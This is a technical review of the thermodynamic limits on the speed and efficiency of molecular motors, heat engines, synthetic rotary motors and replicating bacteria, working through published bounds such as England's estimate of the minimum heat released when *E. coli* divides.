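The best way to erase a bit also depends on the time available. Suppose a bead sits in one of two wells, which stand for 0 and 1. A slow erasure moves the bead from the middle of the wrong well to the middle of the right one. Proesmans and colleagues found that when time is very short, it is better to push the bead just across the boundary between the wells and block its way back. The bead then settles into the right well without further work. The push covers half the distance, so it needs a quarter of the excess energy that the slow method would need in the same time.

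The ideal procedure requires sudden jumps in the forces on the bead, which laboratory equipment can only approximate. It also assumes complete control over those forces at every point. A real device with less control has a larger C, and a machine that has to provide its own control may use extra energy to do so.

A smaller bit takes less energy to erase quickly. If the two wells are half as far apart and the friction is the same, the device can erase the bit four times as fast with the same excess energy.

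### Power, efficiency and steadiness

Jacobi's result and the ATP model each assume a particular relation between driving force and speed. A more general limit also accounts for steadiness. Collisions make a molecular motor's progress irregular, so identical motors that start together gradually spread out along their tracks. A diffusion coefficient D measures how fast they spread.

The thermodynamic uncertainty relation connects this spread with energy use. For a motor with average speed v, in metres per second, it requires that

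energy dissipated per second ≥ kBT v²/D.

A motor that moves quickly and regularly must therefore dissipate a lot. Pietzonka, Barato and Seifert (2016), in *Universal bound on the efficiency of molecular motors*, turned this relation into a limit on efficiency. If the motor pulls against a force f, its power is fv, and its efficiency is fv divided by the sum of fv and the energy dissipated per second. Putting in the smallest permitted dissipation gives

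η ≤ 1/(1 + v·kBT/(Df)).

An experimenter can measure v, D and f without knowing how the motor works inside. An equivalent version uses the randomness parameter, r = 2D/(vd), where d is the length of a step:

η ≤ r/(r + 2kBT/w).

A motor that steps only forward, with steps occurring independently at a fixed rate, has r = 1. A motor whose cycle has several stages of similar duration steps more regularly and has a smaller r. At 10 kBT of work per step, a motor with r = 1 can be at most 83% efficient, and one with r = 0.3 at most 60%.

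The limit is close to the true efficiency only near stall. For the δ = 0 motor on ATP, the limit is 92% when the actual efficiency is 90%, but 83% when the actual efficiency is 50%. *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (Seifert, 2025) notes that the limit can be quite loose for some models of motors, though researchers have applied it to kinesin data. The proof assumes that the machine's future depends only on its present state, at some level of detail, and that friction dominates its motion. Both assumptions are reasonable for a protein motor in water.

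Pietzonka and Seifert (2018), in *Universal trade-off between power, efficiency, and constancy in steady-state heat engines*, derived the corresponding limit for heat engines that run continuously:

P × η/(ηC − η) × kBTc/ΔP ≤ 1/2.

In this formula, ηC is the Carnot limit and ΔP measures how much the power fluctuates over time. An engine can combine any two of high power, near-Carnot efficiency and steady output, but not all three. Replacing ηC with 1 and Tc with T gives the earlier limit on η for a motor at a single temperature. As that motor's η approaches 100%, the middle factor grows without limit, so the power must fall to zero unless the fluctuations grow.

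That exception matters for how good a nanomachine could be. If a new design makes every transition in a 99% efficient motor's cycle a thousand times faster, its speed v and diffusion coefficient D both become a thousand times larger. The ratio v/D stays the same, and so does the limit on efficiency. The new motor delivers a thousand times the power at the same 99% efficiency. Its ΔP is also a thousand times larger, but its progress at each step is no less regular than before.

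Pietzonka and Seifert describe a model engine in which a particle circulates between two temperatures. Ordinarily the engine's power vanishes as its efficiency approaches the Carnot limit. The power can stay finite if the particle's mobility increases at the same time, but fluctuations then grow.

An engine made of many cooperating parts can also avoid the usual trade-off between power and efficiency. *A Minimal Model for Carnot Efficiency at Maximum Power* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) analyses a heat engine that switches between a low-energy state and a high-energy state with vastly more possible arrangements. The larger this difference in arrangements, the more sharply the engine switches when the temperature changes, and the closer its efficiency at maximum power comes to the Carnot limit. If the Carnot limit is 50%, the paper's approximate formula gives 96% of that limit at maximum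 power for an engine of about 150 units. The model assumes that all the units interact at once, which is unrealistic, although the paper cites work in which units that interact only in pairs have a similar advantage. The result is for a heat engine, so it does not carry over directly to a motor that runs on ATP, but it does show that the 50% rule depends on how a machine works.

### Exact limits from 2025 and 2026

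Recent work has made the trade-off more precise, mostly for heat engines. A standard model assumes that the waste in each stage of an engine's cycle is inversely proportional to the time the stage takes, as in slow erasure. Earlier formulas for the best power at a given efficiency were exact only in extreme cases, where the hot stage or the cold stage caused nearly all the waste. *Exact bound of power-efficiency trade-off in finite-time thermodynamic cycles* (Zhai, Yue and Sun, 2025) gives an exact formula for every case in between.

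Their formulas show how much the answer depends on the engine. If an engine's Carnot limit is close to 100% and its hot and cold stages are equally prone to waste, it delivers its maximum power at 67% efficiency and can still deliver two thirds of that maximum at 90% efficiency. In the extreme cases, where only one stage causes waste, the engine can deliver either 36% or 90% of its maximum power at 90% efficiency, depending on which stage it is. *Geometric Formulation of Power-Efficiency Bounds in Carnot-like Engines* (2026) studies similar limits with a diagram that represents each efficiency as a straight line. The lines that just touch the attainable region give the best and worst efficiencies at a given power.

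These results express power as a fraction of each engine's maximum. Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for that maximum, which depends on how much each stage's losses grow as it runs faster. Halving the coefficients for this growth doubles the maximum power and leaves the curve unchanged.

Slowing down doesn't always reduce power. Chen, Chen and Ma (2026), in *Finite-Time Thermodynamics of an Autonomous Information Machine*, studied a device that has no outside operator. A tape carries bits past a two-state component, which interacts with each bit for a time τ. Heat flowing from a hot reservoir to a cold one can drive the component to erase information on the tape. The paper defines the machine's power P as the information it erases per second, and derives the limit

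P(1 − η)/η ≤ 𝒟/τ,

where 𝒟 measures how different the incoming bits are from those that would leave after an unlimited interaction. Under some conditions, the power and the efficiency both rise as τ increases from zero, until the power reaches its peak. A machine that hurries each bit past too quickly can then improve on both measures by slowing down. Only beyond the peak does more efficiency cost power. The power also stays finite however short the interaction is, because the component can change state only at its own internal rate.

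Some engines use measurement and feedback to extract work at a single temperature. *Thermodynamics of Speed and Efficiency with Quantum Feedback* (2026) shows that their power falls to zero as their efficiency approaches 100%, as long as their mobility, which describes how readily a particular engine operates, stays within a fixed bound. The limit on their power therefore depends on mobility as well as efficiency.

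### The kinetic prefactor cancels out

Every formula for a motor's power contains a factor that multiplies the whole expression, such as L in Jacobi's case or the kinetic prefactor k in the ATP model. This factor changes the height of the power curve but not the load at which it peaks. In the ATP model, k cancels when the derivative is set to zero, so the efficiency at maximum power depends only on Δμ/kBT and δ. The formula of Van den Broeck and colleagues for this efficiency also doesn't contain the motor's basic stepping rate.

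*Information-driven stepping in dimeric transport motors* (Patrón Castro and Sivak, 2026) makes the same separation in a more detailed model of walking motors. One of the motor's two heads holds on to the track while the other moves, and then they switch roles. The free energy from the fuel determines how strongly these switches favour forward motion. A separate function sets how often the heads would switch without any fuel, and thermodynamics does not fix its size. Liang and colleagues likewise treat the cycle time of their heat engine as a constant, because thermodynamics does not in general constrain it.

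If two ATP motors with δ = 0 differ a thousandfold in k, their maximum power also differs a thousandfold, but both reach it at 85.5% efficiency.

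## What sets the speed of a molecular machine

Each cycle of a molecular machine takes time because fuel has to arrive, the molecule has to cross energy barriers as it changes shape, the surrounding water resists its movement, and waste has to leave. These delays determine the kinetic prefactor.

F1-ATPase is a good example because its rates are well known. It is the half of ATP synthase that makes ATP. When separated from the other half, Fo, it runs in reverse, splitting ATP and turning a central shaft. Experimenters anchor F1 to a surface, attach a bead to the shaft and record how fast the bead turns. Yang and Dill (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, describe the rotation as a cycle of two transitions. In the first, ATP binds and the shaft turns about 90 degrees. In the second, the motor splits the ATP and releases ADP and phosphate while the shaft turns another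 30 degrees. The rates come from Gerritsma and Gaspard's 2010 model, which reproduces single-molecule measurements.

### Barriers, fuel and friction

With energies in units of kBT, Yang and Dill write the rate of a transition as

k = 𝒩 exp(−(B − E)) exp(f/2),

where 𝒩 is an overall time scale, B is the height of the barrier, E is the energy of the starting state, and f is the part of the driving force that acts on this transition. The reverse transition crosses the same barrier, so lowering B speeds up both directions equally. The driving force doesn't change, and neither does the efficiency at a given load. Lowering a barrier by 7 kBT makes the transition about 1,100 times as fast.

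Some barriers affect a motor's speed far more than others. Yang and Dill modelled F1 with very little ATP (0.49 micromolar), 100 micromolar ADP, 1 millimolar phosphate and a bead 160 nanometres wide. With their rate constants, ATP binds to an empty motor about 11 times a second, and an occupied motor releases its products about 300 times a second. Lowering the barrier to ATP binding by 1 kBT would make this motor 2.6 times as fast, but lowering the barrier to product release by the same amount would speed it up by only 2%. At 2 millimolar ATP, a concentration typical of cells, binding takes about 20 microseconds, and product release becomes the slower step.

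The concentration of fuel affects a motor's speed even when the energy per fuel molecule stays the same. The free energy of ATP depends on the ratio of its concentration to those of ADP and phosphate, while the rate at which ATP reaches the motor depends only on the ATP concentration. Diluting both ATP and ADP a hundredfold, with phosphate unchanged, leaves the energy per ATP at 13.8 kBT but slows the motor in the model from 9.8 cycles a second to 0.11.

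Friction also affects the speed. In the same model, F1 would complete the product-release transition about 390 times a second with no bead attached. The 160-nanometre bead reduces this to 300. A bead twice as wide has eight times the rotational drag and reduces the rate to about 110.

### Storing and splitting work

A machine can also gain speed by dividing its energy changes better between its steps. *Mechanisms for achieving high speed and efficiency in biomolecular machines* (Wagoner and Dill, 2019) models a machine with a chemical step, which does no work, and a mechanical step, which does all of it. If the fuel releases all its energy in the chemical step, that step is very fast, but the mechanical step has to go uphill in energy without help. The machine then spends nearly all its time waiting for a chance series of collisions to push it through the mechanical step.

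The remedy is to store part of the fuel's energy in the machine's shape, like drawing a bow, and release it during the mechanical step. The machine runs fastest when the two forward barriers are equal. This requires storing

ΔG = Δμ/2 + wδ/2 + (gm − gc)/2,

where gm and gc are the intrinsic barriers of the mechanical and chemical steps and δ is the load distribution factor. For Δμ = 20 kBT, w = 12 kBT, δ = 1 and equal intrinsic barriers, the best amount is 16 kBT. Storing all 20 kBT would make the chemical step the bottleneck and slow the machine about 27-fold.

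The work can also be split into substeps. A machine gets over four barriers of 10 kBT far sooner than one barrier of 40 kBT, because the waiting time rises exponentially with the height of a barrier but only adds up over several barriers. Wagoner and Dill's equations give the following speeds for the same fuel and work per cycle:

| Design | Efficiency | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanical step, nothing stored | 60% | 1 |
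| Two substeps, nothing stored | 60% | 200 |
| Four substeps, nothing stored | 60% | 1,700 |
| One mechanical step, 10 kBT stored | 60% | 22,000 |
| One mechanical step, 16 kBT stored | 60% | 4.4 million |

All five machines dissipate 8 kBT per cycle, but the fastest completes over four million cycles in the time the slowest takes for one. Adding more substeps eventually stops helping because each has an intrinsic barrier, and in this example the gain peaks at about seven.

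Proteins use these methods. Myosin II, the motor in muscle, makes its 6-nanometre stroke in two substeps, and myosin V, which carries cargo, makes its 36-nanometre step in three. ATP synthase alternates the passage of individual protons with the stages of making ATP, which divides the work among several movements.

Wagoner and Dill also compared laboratory measurements of six machines. As their efficiency rose, all six lost much less speed than a machine with a single barrier would. The sodium–potassium pump, which spreads its work over the whole cycle, lost the least. RNA polymerase, which copies DNA into RNA, lost the most, perhaps because it separates the two DNA strands several base pairs away from where its chemistry happens, which may make it hard to apply stored energy to separating them. The comparison expresses each speed as a fraction of that machine's own maximum, so it doesn't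 show whether any of them is fast compared with other possible designs.

Some structural changes do bring a trade-off. *Design principles and optimal performance for molecular motors under realistic constraints* (Tu and Cao, 2018) models motors that can sometimes step without using fuel. A stronger interaction between such a motor and its track produces more power on each forward step, but also more spontaneous back steps, which waste energy. The most efficient design balances the two, and its efficiency can still be close to 100%. To generate high power at the loads that occur in cells, the motor also has to take its forward steps within a narrow range of positions.

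In *Theoretical efficiency limits and speed-efficiency trade-off in myosin motors*, Vilfan and Šarlah (2023) calculated the highest possible efficiency for models in which many motors repeatedly grab and release a filament. If each motor has only two states in which it holds the filament, the limit is 42%. With three such states, efficiencies well above 90% are possible in theory, but only if the motor is far stiffer than muscle myosin. The best slow motors are stiff and use most of their free energy in the working stroke, while the best fast motors are softer and use more of it to release ADP. The model expresses speed in multiples of the ATP binding rate times the stroke length, so a faster binding rate would raise every speed without affecting this trade-off.

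### Physical ceilings on speed

Drag limits how fast a body can move through water with a given supply of energy. A sphere 10 nanometres across that takes 8-nanometre steps, like kinesin's, would lose about 1.5 kBT per step to drag at a million steps a second. At ten million steps a second, it would lose about 15 kBT per step, most of the energy in one ATP. Kinesin takes about 100 steps a second, so drag on the motor itself would still use little energy if it stepped ten thousand times faster. A large cargo would reduce the speed possible with the same energy in proportion to the cargo's width.

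Fuel reaches the motor by diffusion. A site about a nanometre across can capture small molecules at no more than about 10⁹ per molar per second, which allows about two million arrivals a second at 2 millimolar ATP. At that concentration F1 would bind ATP about 45,000 times a second, but its slower product-release step limits it to about 300 cycles a second.

Molecules can rearrange over a barrier at a maximum rate of roughly kBT/h, where h is Planck's constant. At room temperature this is 6 × 10¹² times a second. A step that happens 100 times a second therefore has an effective barrier of about 25 kBT.

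| Ceiling | Approximate rate per second | Multiple of kinesin's 100 steps/s |
|---|---|---|
| Drag of 1.5 kBT per 8 nm step on a 10 nm body | 10⁶ | 10,000 |
| Arrival of ATP at 2 millimolar | 2 × 10⁶ | 20,000 |
| Molecular rearrangement with no barrier | 6 × 10¹² | 60 billion |

Proteins can get close to the lower two ceilings when the job is simple. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water, completes about a million reactions a second. A motor's job is harder because it has to make large movements in the right order without letting go of its track.

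Selective binding also slows a machine down. A molecule that binds tightly leaves slowly, because the rate of leaving equals the rate constant for binding times the dissociation constant (the concentration at which the molecule fills half the available sites). If half the sites are filled at 1 micromolar, a site can release only about 1,000 molecules a second, even when binding is as fast as diffusion allows. A machine that picks its parts out of a dilute mixture may need such tight binding, whereas one with a concentrated, pure supply could bind more loosely and run faster.

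These ceilings show what physics allows, but not that anyone could build a motor that takes a million steps a second. Every stage of its cycle would have to be fast, because one slow stage would slow the whole cycle.

### Eleven motors and pumps

The best evidence that natural machines are near the Pareto front comes from Wagoner and Dill's 2019 paper, *Opposing Pressures of Speed and Efficiency Guide the Evolution of Molecular Machines*. They looked at 11 motors and ion pumps whose fuel energy and work per cycle in living cells are known, and calculated how much work each machine would do if evolution had found the best balance of speed and efficiency.

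They scored performance as

performance = ηᵅ/t,

where η is the efficiency, t is the time per cycle, and α is the weight on efficiency. With α = 1, this is the power output per unit of fuel energy. Nobody knows how much weight evolution gives to efficiency, so they tried values of α from 1 to 4.

Five of the machines use their fuel's energy mainly in the mechanical step: myosin II, two ion exchangers, and the ATP synthases of animals and *E. coli*. Such machines can be fast and efficient together, up to a point where any further gain in one costs a lot of the other. The best amount of work is about

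w₀ = Δμ₀ − kBT ln(Δμ₀/kBT),

where the subscripts mean that the energies leave out contributions from differences in concentration. Changing α from 1 to 4 moves this optimum by only 11%, so the prediction hardly depends on evolution's unknown priorities.

Myosin II pulls with a force of 6 piconewtons over 6 nanometres, doing about 9 kBT of work, close to the predicted 9.8 kBT. The other four machines also lie close to the predicted line. A machine can be optimal by this standard and still waste most of the energy in its fuel. Myosin is only about 35% efficient, which the model accounts for by assuming that the part of ATP's free energy that comes from concentrations cannot help with the mechanical step.

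The other six machines are ion pumps, for which the model at first predicted that the best amount of work was only a few kBT, much less than real pumps do. The calcium pump SERCA, for example, works against a 20,000-fold difference in concentration. Wagoner and Dill reasoned that cells need these large differences, so they fixed the work per ion and asked how many ions a pump should move per cycle. The model predicted the exact number for every pump except the sodium–potassium pump, which moves five ions instead of the predicted four. Wagoner and Dill suggest that the model may be too simple, or that efficiency matters more for this pump because it uses so much of a cell's ATP.

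They then used a more detailed model of ATP synthase. Protons flowing through Fo turn a ring, and each full turn makes three ATP molecules. The ring has 8 subunits in animals and 15 in the photosynthetic bacterium *Spirulina platensis*, and each subunit carries one proton per turn. A larger ring uses more protons for the same three ATP, but it works like a lower gear and makes ATP faster. With 18 kBT stored per ATP and a proton-driving voltage of 200 millivolts, the efficiency is about 87% with 8 subunits and 46% with 15.

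The ring sizes of five species fit a rule of maximising efficiency while keeping the ATP synthesis rate above about 65 per second. *Spirulina* and chloroplasts have a low voltage across their membranes, so smaller rings might make ATP too slowly. One or two mutations can change the number of subunits, so natural selection has had many opportunities to favour the best size. Wagoner and Dill conclude that these machines are better optimised for efficiency than for speed.

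The model agrees impressively well with the data for one so simple. This agreement makes it unlikely that a small change in load or gearing would greatly improve these machines, but it is weaker evidence that they are the best possible machines of any kind. Wagoner and Dill's first choice of which quantity evolution could adjust failed for the pumps, so they chose another. They also describe their assumption about how the fuel's energy is divided between the steps as a sensible approximation, not a physical law.

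The optimum is calculated with the barriers and a frequency factor, k₀, held fixed. The factor k₀ multiplies every rate in the model and, like the prefactor in the ATP model, has no effect on the best load. The tests on the 11 machines use their energies and ion counts, and do not compare their absolute speeds with those of other possible designs. The data therefore suggest that each machine suits its load, but we can't tell from them whether a machine with lower barriers could do the same job much faster.

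High efficiency may not require much fine-tuning anyway. Lin (2022), in *A general efficiency relation for molecular machines*, derived a limit for machines whose purpose is to use up energy, such as those that haul cargo against drag:

P ≤ 1 − exp(−Δμ(1 − η)/kBT),

where P is the net forward flow as a fraction of all forward flow. Cells keep ATP about 24 kBT away from equilibrium. At that driving energy, a machine with 80% efficiency can have a P of 99%, so the trade-off between the two almost disappears. Lin concludes that molecular machines are efficient mainly because cells keep the concentration of fuel high. But the formula gives an upper limit, and a badly designed machine can still waste most of its fuel.

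### Backsteps and kinetic capacity

The 2019 study of 11 machines held the barriers fixed. In 2026, Yang and Dill examined what happens when a designer can change them. They compared the traffic τ, the total number of transitions per second in both directions, with J, the net number of cycles per second. A machine that often goes back and forth has a lot of traffic but makes little progress.

For a cycle of two transitions, they derive

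J/τ ≤ ½ tanh(ℱ/2), where ℱ = (Δμ − w)/(2kBT).

ℱ is half the driving force in units of kBT. Each full cycle needs two forward transitions, so J/τ cannot exceed one half even if the machine never goes backwards. In the proof, the logarithms of the ratios of forward to backward flow across each transition must sum to the driving force divided by kBT. Under this constraint, J is largest for a given total traffic when both transitions carry equal traffic.

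F1 in the test tube falls well short of this limit. With no torque on the shaft, Yang and Dill's rate constants give a J/τ of about 0.15, against a maximum of 0.50. The motor releases its products about 32 times a second, but ADP and phosphate rebind and undo about 22 of these releases. If the same total traffic were shared equally, the motor would complete about 32 cycles a second instead of 9.8. Yang and Dill conclude that the motor loses speed through futile backsteps, and that changing the barriers could correct the imbalance.

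This result depends heavily on the low concentration of ATP. ADP was about 200 times as plentiful as ATP, so an empty motor was more likely to rebind its products than to bind new ATP. With 2 millimolar ATP and everything else unchanged, the same rate constants give J/τ of almost exactly 0.50. That figure is an extrapolation, because the two-transition model assumes that ATP binds slowly. Still, the calculation gives little reason to think that F1 wastes many steps when ATP is plentiful. In a cell, F1 also normally runs in the opposite direction, making ATP.

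J/τ measures neither absolute speed nor thermodynamic efficiency. Day's *The Efficiency of Tandem Molecular Machines* reports that isolated F1 can reach nearly 100% thermodynamic efficiency in single-molecule experiments. It also describes a theoretical analysis by Leighton and Sivak in which machines made of two coupled parts, like Fo and F1, give up some efficiency for speed.

Yang and Dill claim more broadly that speed, accuracy and low energy use conflict only when a machine reaches the limit of its kinetic capacity. They demonstrated this for proofreading enzymes, not for motors. One such enzyme, DNA polymerase, copies DNA one base at a time and sometimes removes the base it has just added. This corrects most mistakes but also discards some correct bases, which takes extra time and energy.

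In their model of the DNA polymerase of a virus called T7, one of the limits is

(correct bases added per second) + (correct bases discarded per second) ≤ τ,

where τ is here the traffic through the first binding step for correct bases. Below this limit, the enzyme's rates can in principle change so that it becomes faster, more accurate and cheaper to run at the same time. Yang and Dill calculated a series of such changes starting from the natural enzyme. Whenever the series reached a traffic limit, they raised that limit tenfold and continued. Eventually the energy cost could fall further only if the proofreading cycle ran backwards and made fuel.

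So the calculation assumes that a designer can keep raising the enzyme's kinetic capacity. That capacity depends on barriers, diffusion and friction, and the model does not establish whether any real protein could have the required rates. It does show that thermodynamics alone does not require a trade-off among the three measures.

Another of their results supports the view that evolution has done well. Raising just the barrier that slows the removal of correct bases increases speed and accuracy and reduces energy use. But in both the T7 polymerase and the *E. coli* ribosome, this barrier is already so high that raising it further would bring almost no benefit. Evolution seems to have already made this easy improvement, though improvements that require many rates to change together may remain.

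### Synthetic motors

Chemists have begun to build small molecular motors that run continuously on chemical fuel, and the speed and efficiency of these motors can vary separately. In one family, one ring of atoms rotates relative to another around a single bond. The fuel is a carbodiimide, a reactive molecule that the motor helps combine with water. According to Chemistry World, the first of these motors turned about once every three hours and went the wrong way once every three or four turns.

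For these motors, fuel efficiency means the net number of forward turns per molecule of fuel, not thermodynamic efficiency, which is the share of free energy that becomes work. F1 has a fuel efficiency of only one third because it uses three ATP per turn, even though it can convert nearly all of their energy into work. A synthetic motor that spins without a load has a thermodynamic efficiency of zero, whatever its fuel efficiency.

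A different synthetic machine gives the clearest example of speed changing while efficiency stays about the same. In *Tuning the Force, Speed, and Efficiency of an Autonomous Chemically Fueled Information*, Borsley, Leigh and colleagues (2022) tested a ring that moves between two sites on a molecular axle. They varied the fuel and the chemical group that temporarily blocks the ring's path. The slowest combination harnessed 36% (±8 points) of the fuel, and the fastest, which was 7.5 times as fast, harnessed 40% (±4 points). The faster version's blocking group comes off more easily, which shortens the slowest stage of the cycle.

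In the rotary motors, improving one measure has often made another worse. Liu, Mrad and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Influence of the Chemical Fueling System on a Catalysis-Driven Rotary Molecular*, tried different fuels and helper molecules on the original motor. The best combination raised the ratio of forward to backward turns from about 3:1 to 24:1 and the fuel efficiency from 14% to 51%. They found that the motor turned more slowly when its directionality was better.

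*A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor* (Wang, Olivieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a motor with two rings that turn in opposite directions around a shared central part. Relative to each other, the rings initially complete a turn every 2.3 minutes, about 90 times as fast as the original motor. But they make only 1.5 forward turns for each backward one, and only about 10% of the fuel the motor consumes produces net rotation. ATP synthase, at 300 turns a second, is still about 40,000 times as fast.

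The new design accounts for only part of the 90-fold gain. Under identical conditions, the dual motor runs about seven times as fast as the single one. The second ring makes the central part richer in electrons, which speeds up the slowest reaction in the cycle, and the molecule also has twice as many reactive sites. The rest of the gain came from more water, more of the helper molecule and a slightly more acidic solution. Making the solution less acidic reduced the share of fuel that reacted without the motor's help from about 10% to 1%, but slowed the motor.

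Other recent motors favour one direction more strongly or use different chemistry. *Chiral catalysis-driven rotary molecular motors* describes a motor whose own left- or right-handed structure favours one direction by 8:1, and by more than 30:1 with a suitable helper molecule. *Redox-powered autonomous directional C–C bond rotation under enzyme control* describes a motor that runs on an oxidant and a reductant, and whose direction is controlled by enzymes.

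Synthetic motors also show that energetic fuel does not guarantee efficiency. The carbodiimide reaction releases so much free energy that it almost never runs backwards, but half of the fuel the dual motor consumes still goes to cycles that produce no rotation, and more is wasted on backward turns. *It Takes Two to Make a Thing Go Right* (2026) notes that all synthetic motors so far have loose coupling between fuel use and movement, whereas many biological motors are tightly coupled. It also explores whether mechanically linking two loosely coupled motors could make them run faster.

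## Heat, growth rate and yield in whole bacteria

To copy itself, a bacterium has to build a complete set of proteins, membranes and DNA, so testing Cannell's claim about replicators requires a minimum heat output for the whole process, not just for motors and pumps. Jeremy England estimated the least heat a dividing bacterium can release, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion cited his calculation in support of Cannell. The formula includes the division time, so it can also be used to calculate how much faster the bacterium could divide before that minimum exceeded the heat it already releases.

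### From irreversibility to heat

One bacterium with enough food soon becomes two, but nobody has ever seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and food. England (2013) used this irreversibility to derive a minimum for the heat released during replication, in *Statistical physics of self-replication*.

The derivation starts with exact arrangements of atoms. Suppose a system at constant temperature goes from arrangement i to arrangement j and releases heat Q. Then

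P(i → j) / P(j → i) = exp(Q/kBT),

where P is the probability that the change happens within a given time. The forward and backward steps of a molecular motor obey a similar rule.

A phrase like "one bacterium in broth" covers a vast number of arrangements, so England sorted them into groups. Group I contains every arrangement with one bacterium about to start dividing, and group II every arrangement with two. Averaging over all the routes from I to II gives

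Q/kBT + ΔS ≥ ln[P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

Here Q is the average heat, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of the bacteria and their broth, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Together they make up the dissipation, in units of kBT. The equality has become an "at least" because some routes release more heat than others, and these differences are lost in the average.

Now take a simple replicator that makes copies at a rate g, and suppose a new copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate δ. In a short time dt, the probabilities of these events are g dt and δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves England's bound:

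q/kBT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ),

where q and Δs are the heat and entropy change for one copy.

If copying is a million times as fast as this kind of decay, each copy must dissipate at least 14 kBT. Copying ten times faster with the same decay rate adds only 2.3 kBT to the minimum, so the maximum copying speed rises exponentially with dissipation. A replicator that dissipated 10% more than its 14 kBT minimum could copy itself four times as fast at that same dissipation, and one that dissipated twice the minimum could do so a million times as fast.

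Even a replicator exactly at its minimum could speed up. England points out that the bound depends only on the ratio g/δ, so the net growth rate, g − δ, can be as large as you like for the same energy per copy. If a change makes copying and its reverse both a thousand times faster, the minimum stays the same. A motor's kinetic prefactor likewise changes its speed without changing its efficiency.

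### RNA and DNA

England first applied the bound to an RNA molecule that Lincoln and Joyce had evolved in the laboratory. The molecule copies itself by joining two shorter pieces with a single new bond, and its numbers double in an hour. England based the decay rate on the half-life of such a bond in water, about 4 years. These figures give a minimum heat release of about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10.

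That is close to the limit, but the remaining 3 kilocalories per mole are about 5 kBT per molecule. If nothing else changed, the bound would let the RNA copy itself about 150 times as fast for the same heat.

The minimum heat release is higher for more durable molecules. A bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years in water, so joining DNA at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction does. England concluded that a DNA replicator of this kind, doubling every hour, is impossible.

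But cells copy DNA at up to 1,000 base pairs a second. England's explanation is that the copying enzyme uses ATP to clamp itself to the strand, and that a strand with the enzyme attached breaks down much more readily than bare DNA. The decay rate of bare DNA is therefore the wrong one to use, and more generally, a minimum for one way of making a molecule may not apply to another.

### The estimate for *E. coli*

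England considered an *E. coli* cell growing in a rich broth and dividing every 20 minutes. With a dry mass of 0.3 picograms, the cell has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between the amino acids in its proteins. The measured heat is 220 kBT per bond, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per division. This equals the free energy of about 18 billion ATP molecules and is more than four times the heat in Cannell's own estimate, which assumed slower division.

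The bound requires the probability that two bacteria turn back into one within a division time. Nobody can calculate this, so England instead used the probability that water breaks every peptide bond in a cell, which is presumably higher. A single bond lasts about 600 years.

The cell keeps growing in the meantime, which complicates the estimate. If n is the number of bonds at the start, τ the division time and L the lifetime of a bond, the probability p that they all break within a time t is roughly given by

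ln p = n(1 + t/τ) ln(t/L).

A longer t gives each bond more time to break, but it also lets the cell make more bonds. The probability is highest at a time t* that satisfies

τ/t* + ln(t*/L) + 1 = 0,

which is about one minute for *E. coli*. England then ignored the few bonds added during that minute and obtained n(τ/t* + 1) for the size of ln p.

The other bacterium also has to end up where it started, at the beginning of a division. It could stop growing for 20 minutes, but all its enzymes would have to stop working at once, which is far less likely than falling apart. England found a more probable route, in which the second bacterium divides slightly early and one of its daughters falls apart too. With two cells falling apart, the minimum doubles:

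Q/kBT ≥ 2n(τ/t* + 1) − ΔS.

With τ = 20 minutes and t* = 1 minute, the first term is 42 kBT per bond. *E. coli* releases 220 kBT, or 5.2 times as much, which England describes as less than six times the minimum. The comparison leaves out ΔS. Packing loose amino acids into proteins lowers the entropy, while turning oxygen into carbon dioxide raises it, and England allows for a net decrease of at most 10 per bond. Including the full decrease would raise the minimum to 52 kBT and reduce the ratio to 4.2.

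England told MIT News that the bacterium is "relatively close to the maximum efficiency". If the estimate is right, no redesign that kept the same bonds, durability and division time could cut the heat per copy by more than about 80%. This supports Cannell's claim about energy.

### Dividing a thousand times faster

England's formula gives a very different result for speed. If x stands for τ/t*, the minimum is 2(x + 1) kBT per bond, ignoring ΔS, and the equation for t* becomes

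x − ln x = ln(L/τ) − 1.

The division time, τ, appears only inside a logarithm. A division time of 20 minutes gives an ln(L/τ) of 16.6, an x of 18.5 and a minimum of 39 kBT. England's figure of 42 kBT comes from rounding t* to one minute. If the bacterium divided a thousand times faster, every 1.2 seconds, ln(L/τ) would rise to 23.5, x to 25.7 and the minimum to 53 kBT.

| Division time | Speed compared with *E. coli* | Minimum heat per peptide bond | *E. coli*'s actual heat divided by the minimum |
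|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 39 kBT | 5.6 |
| 12 seconds | 100 | 49 kBT | 4.5 |
| 1.2 seconds | 1,000 | 53 kBT | 4.1 |
| 1.2 milliseconds | 1 million | 68 kBT | 3.2 |
| 1.2 microseconds | 1 billion | 82 kBT | 2.7 |

Each tenfold increase in speed adds about 5 kBT per bond to the minimum heat. A bacterium that divided every 1.2 seconds could release as much heat per copy as *E. coli* does and still be four times above the minimum. Adding the full allowance of 10 kBT for entropy raises the minimum only to 63 kBT. The minimum would reach 220 kBT only if the division time fell to roughly 10⁻³⁵ seconds.

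No cell could divide anywhere near that fast, because it has to take in food and its enzymes need time to work. Even to divide in 1.2 seconds, a cell would have to take in food and shed heat a thousand times as fast as *E. coli*. England's formula leaves out these limits from transport and kinetics. A bacterium can therefore be within a factor of six of its minimum heat while thermodynamics permits it to divide many orders of magnitude faster.

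### How reliable the minimum is

The figure of 42 kBT depends heavily on how one models the cell falling apart. A year earlier, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used the formula 2 ln(nL/τ) for the minimum per bond, without allowing for growth. This gave 75 kBT, nearly twice the published figure, so *E. coli* released less than three times the minimum. Under the earlier formula, dividing a thousand times faster would add only 14 kBT, raising the minimum to 89 kBT, so the conclusion about speed holds under either model.

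England expected the true minimum to be higher than 42 kBT. Breaking every peptide bond leaves amino acids and carbon dioxide, but a full reversal would also have to turn the carbon dioxide back into oxygen and food. Including those steps would make the reversal less likely, which would raise the minimum and make *E. coli* look more efficient.

The minimum is also specific to a cell's composition. It is proportional to the number of bonds, so a replicator with half as many would have half the minimum. If the bonds lasted a thousand times as long, the minimum would rise to 53 kBT, as it does for a cell that divides a thousand times faster.

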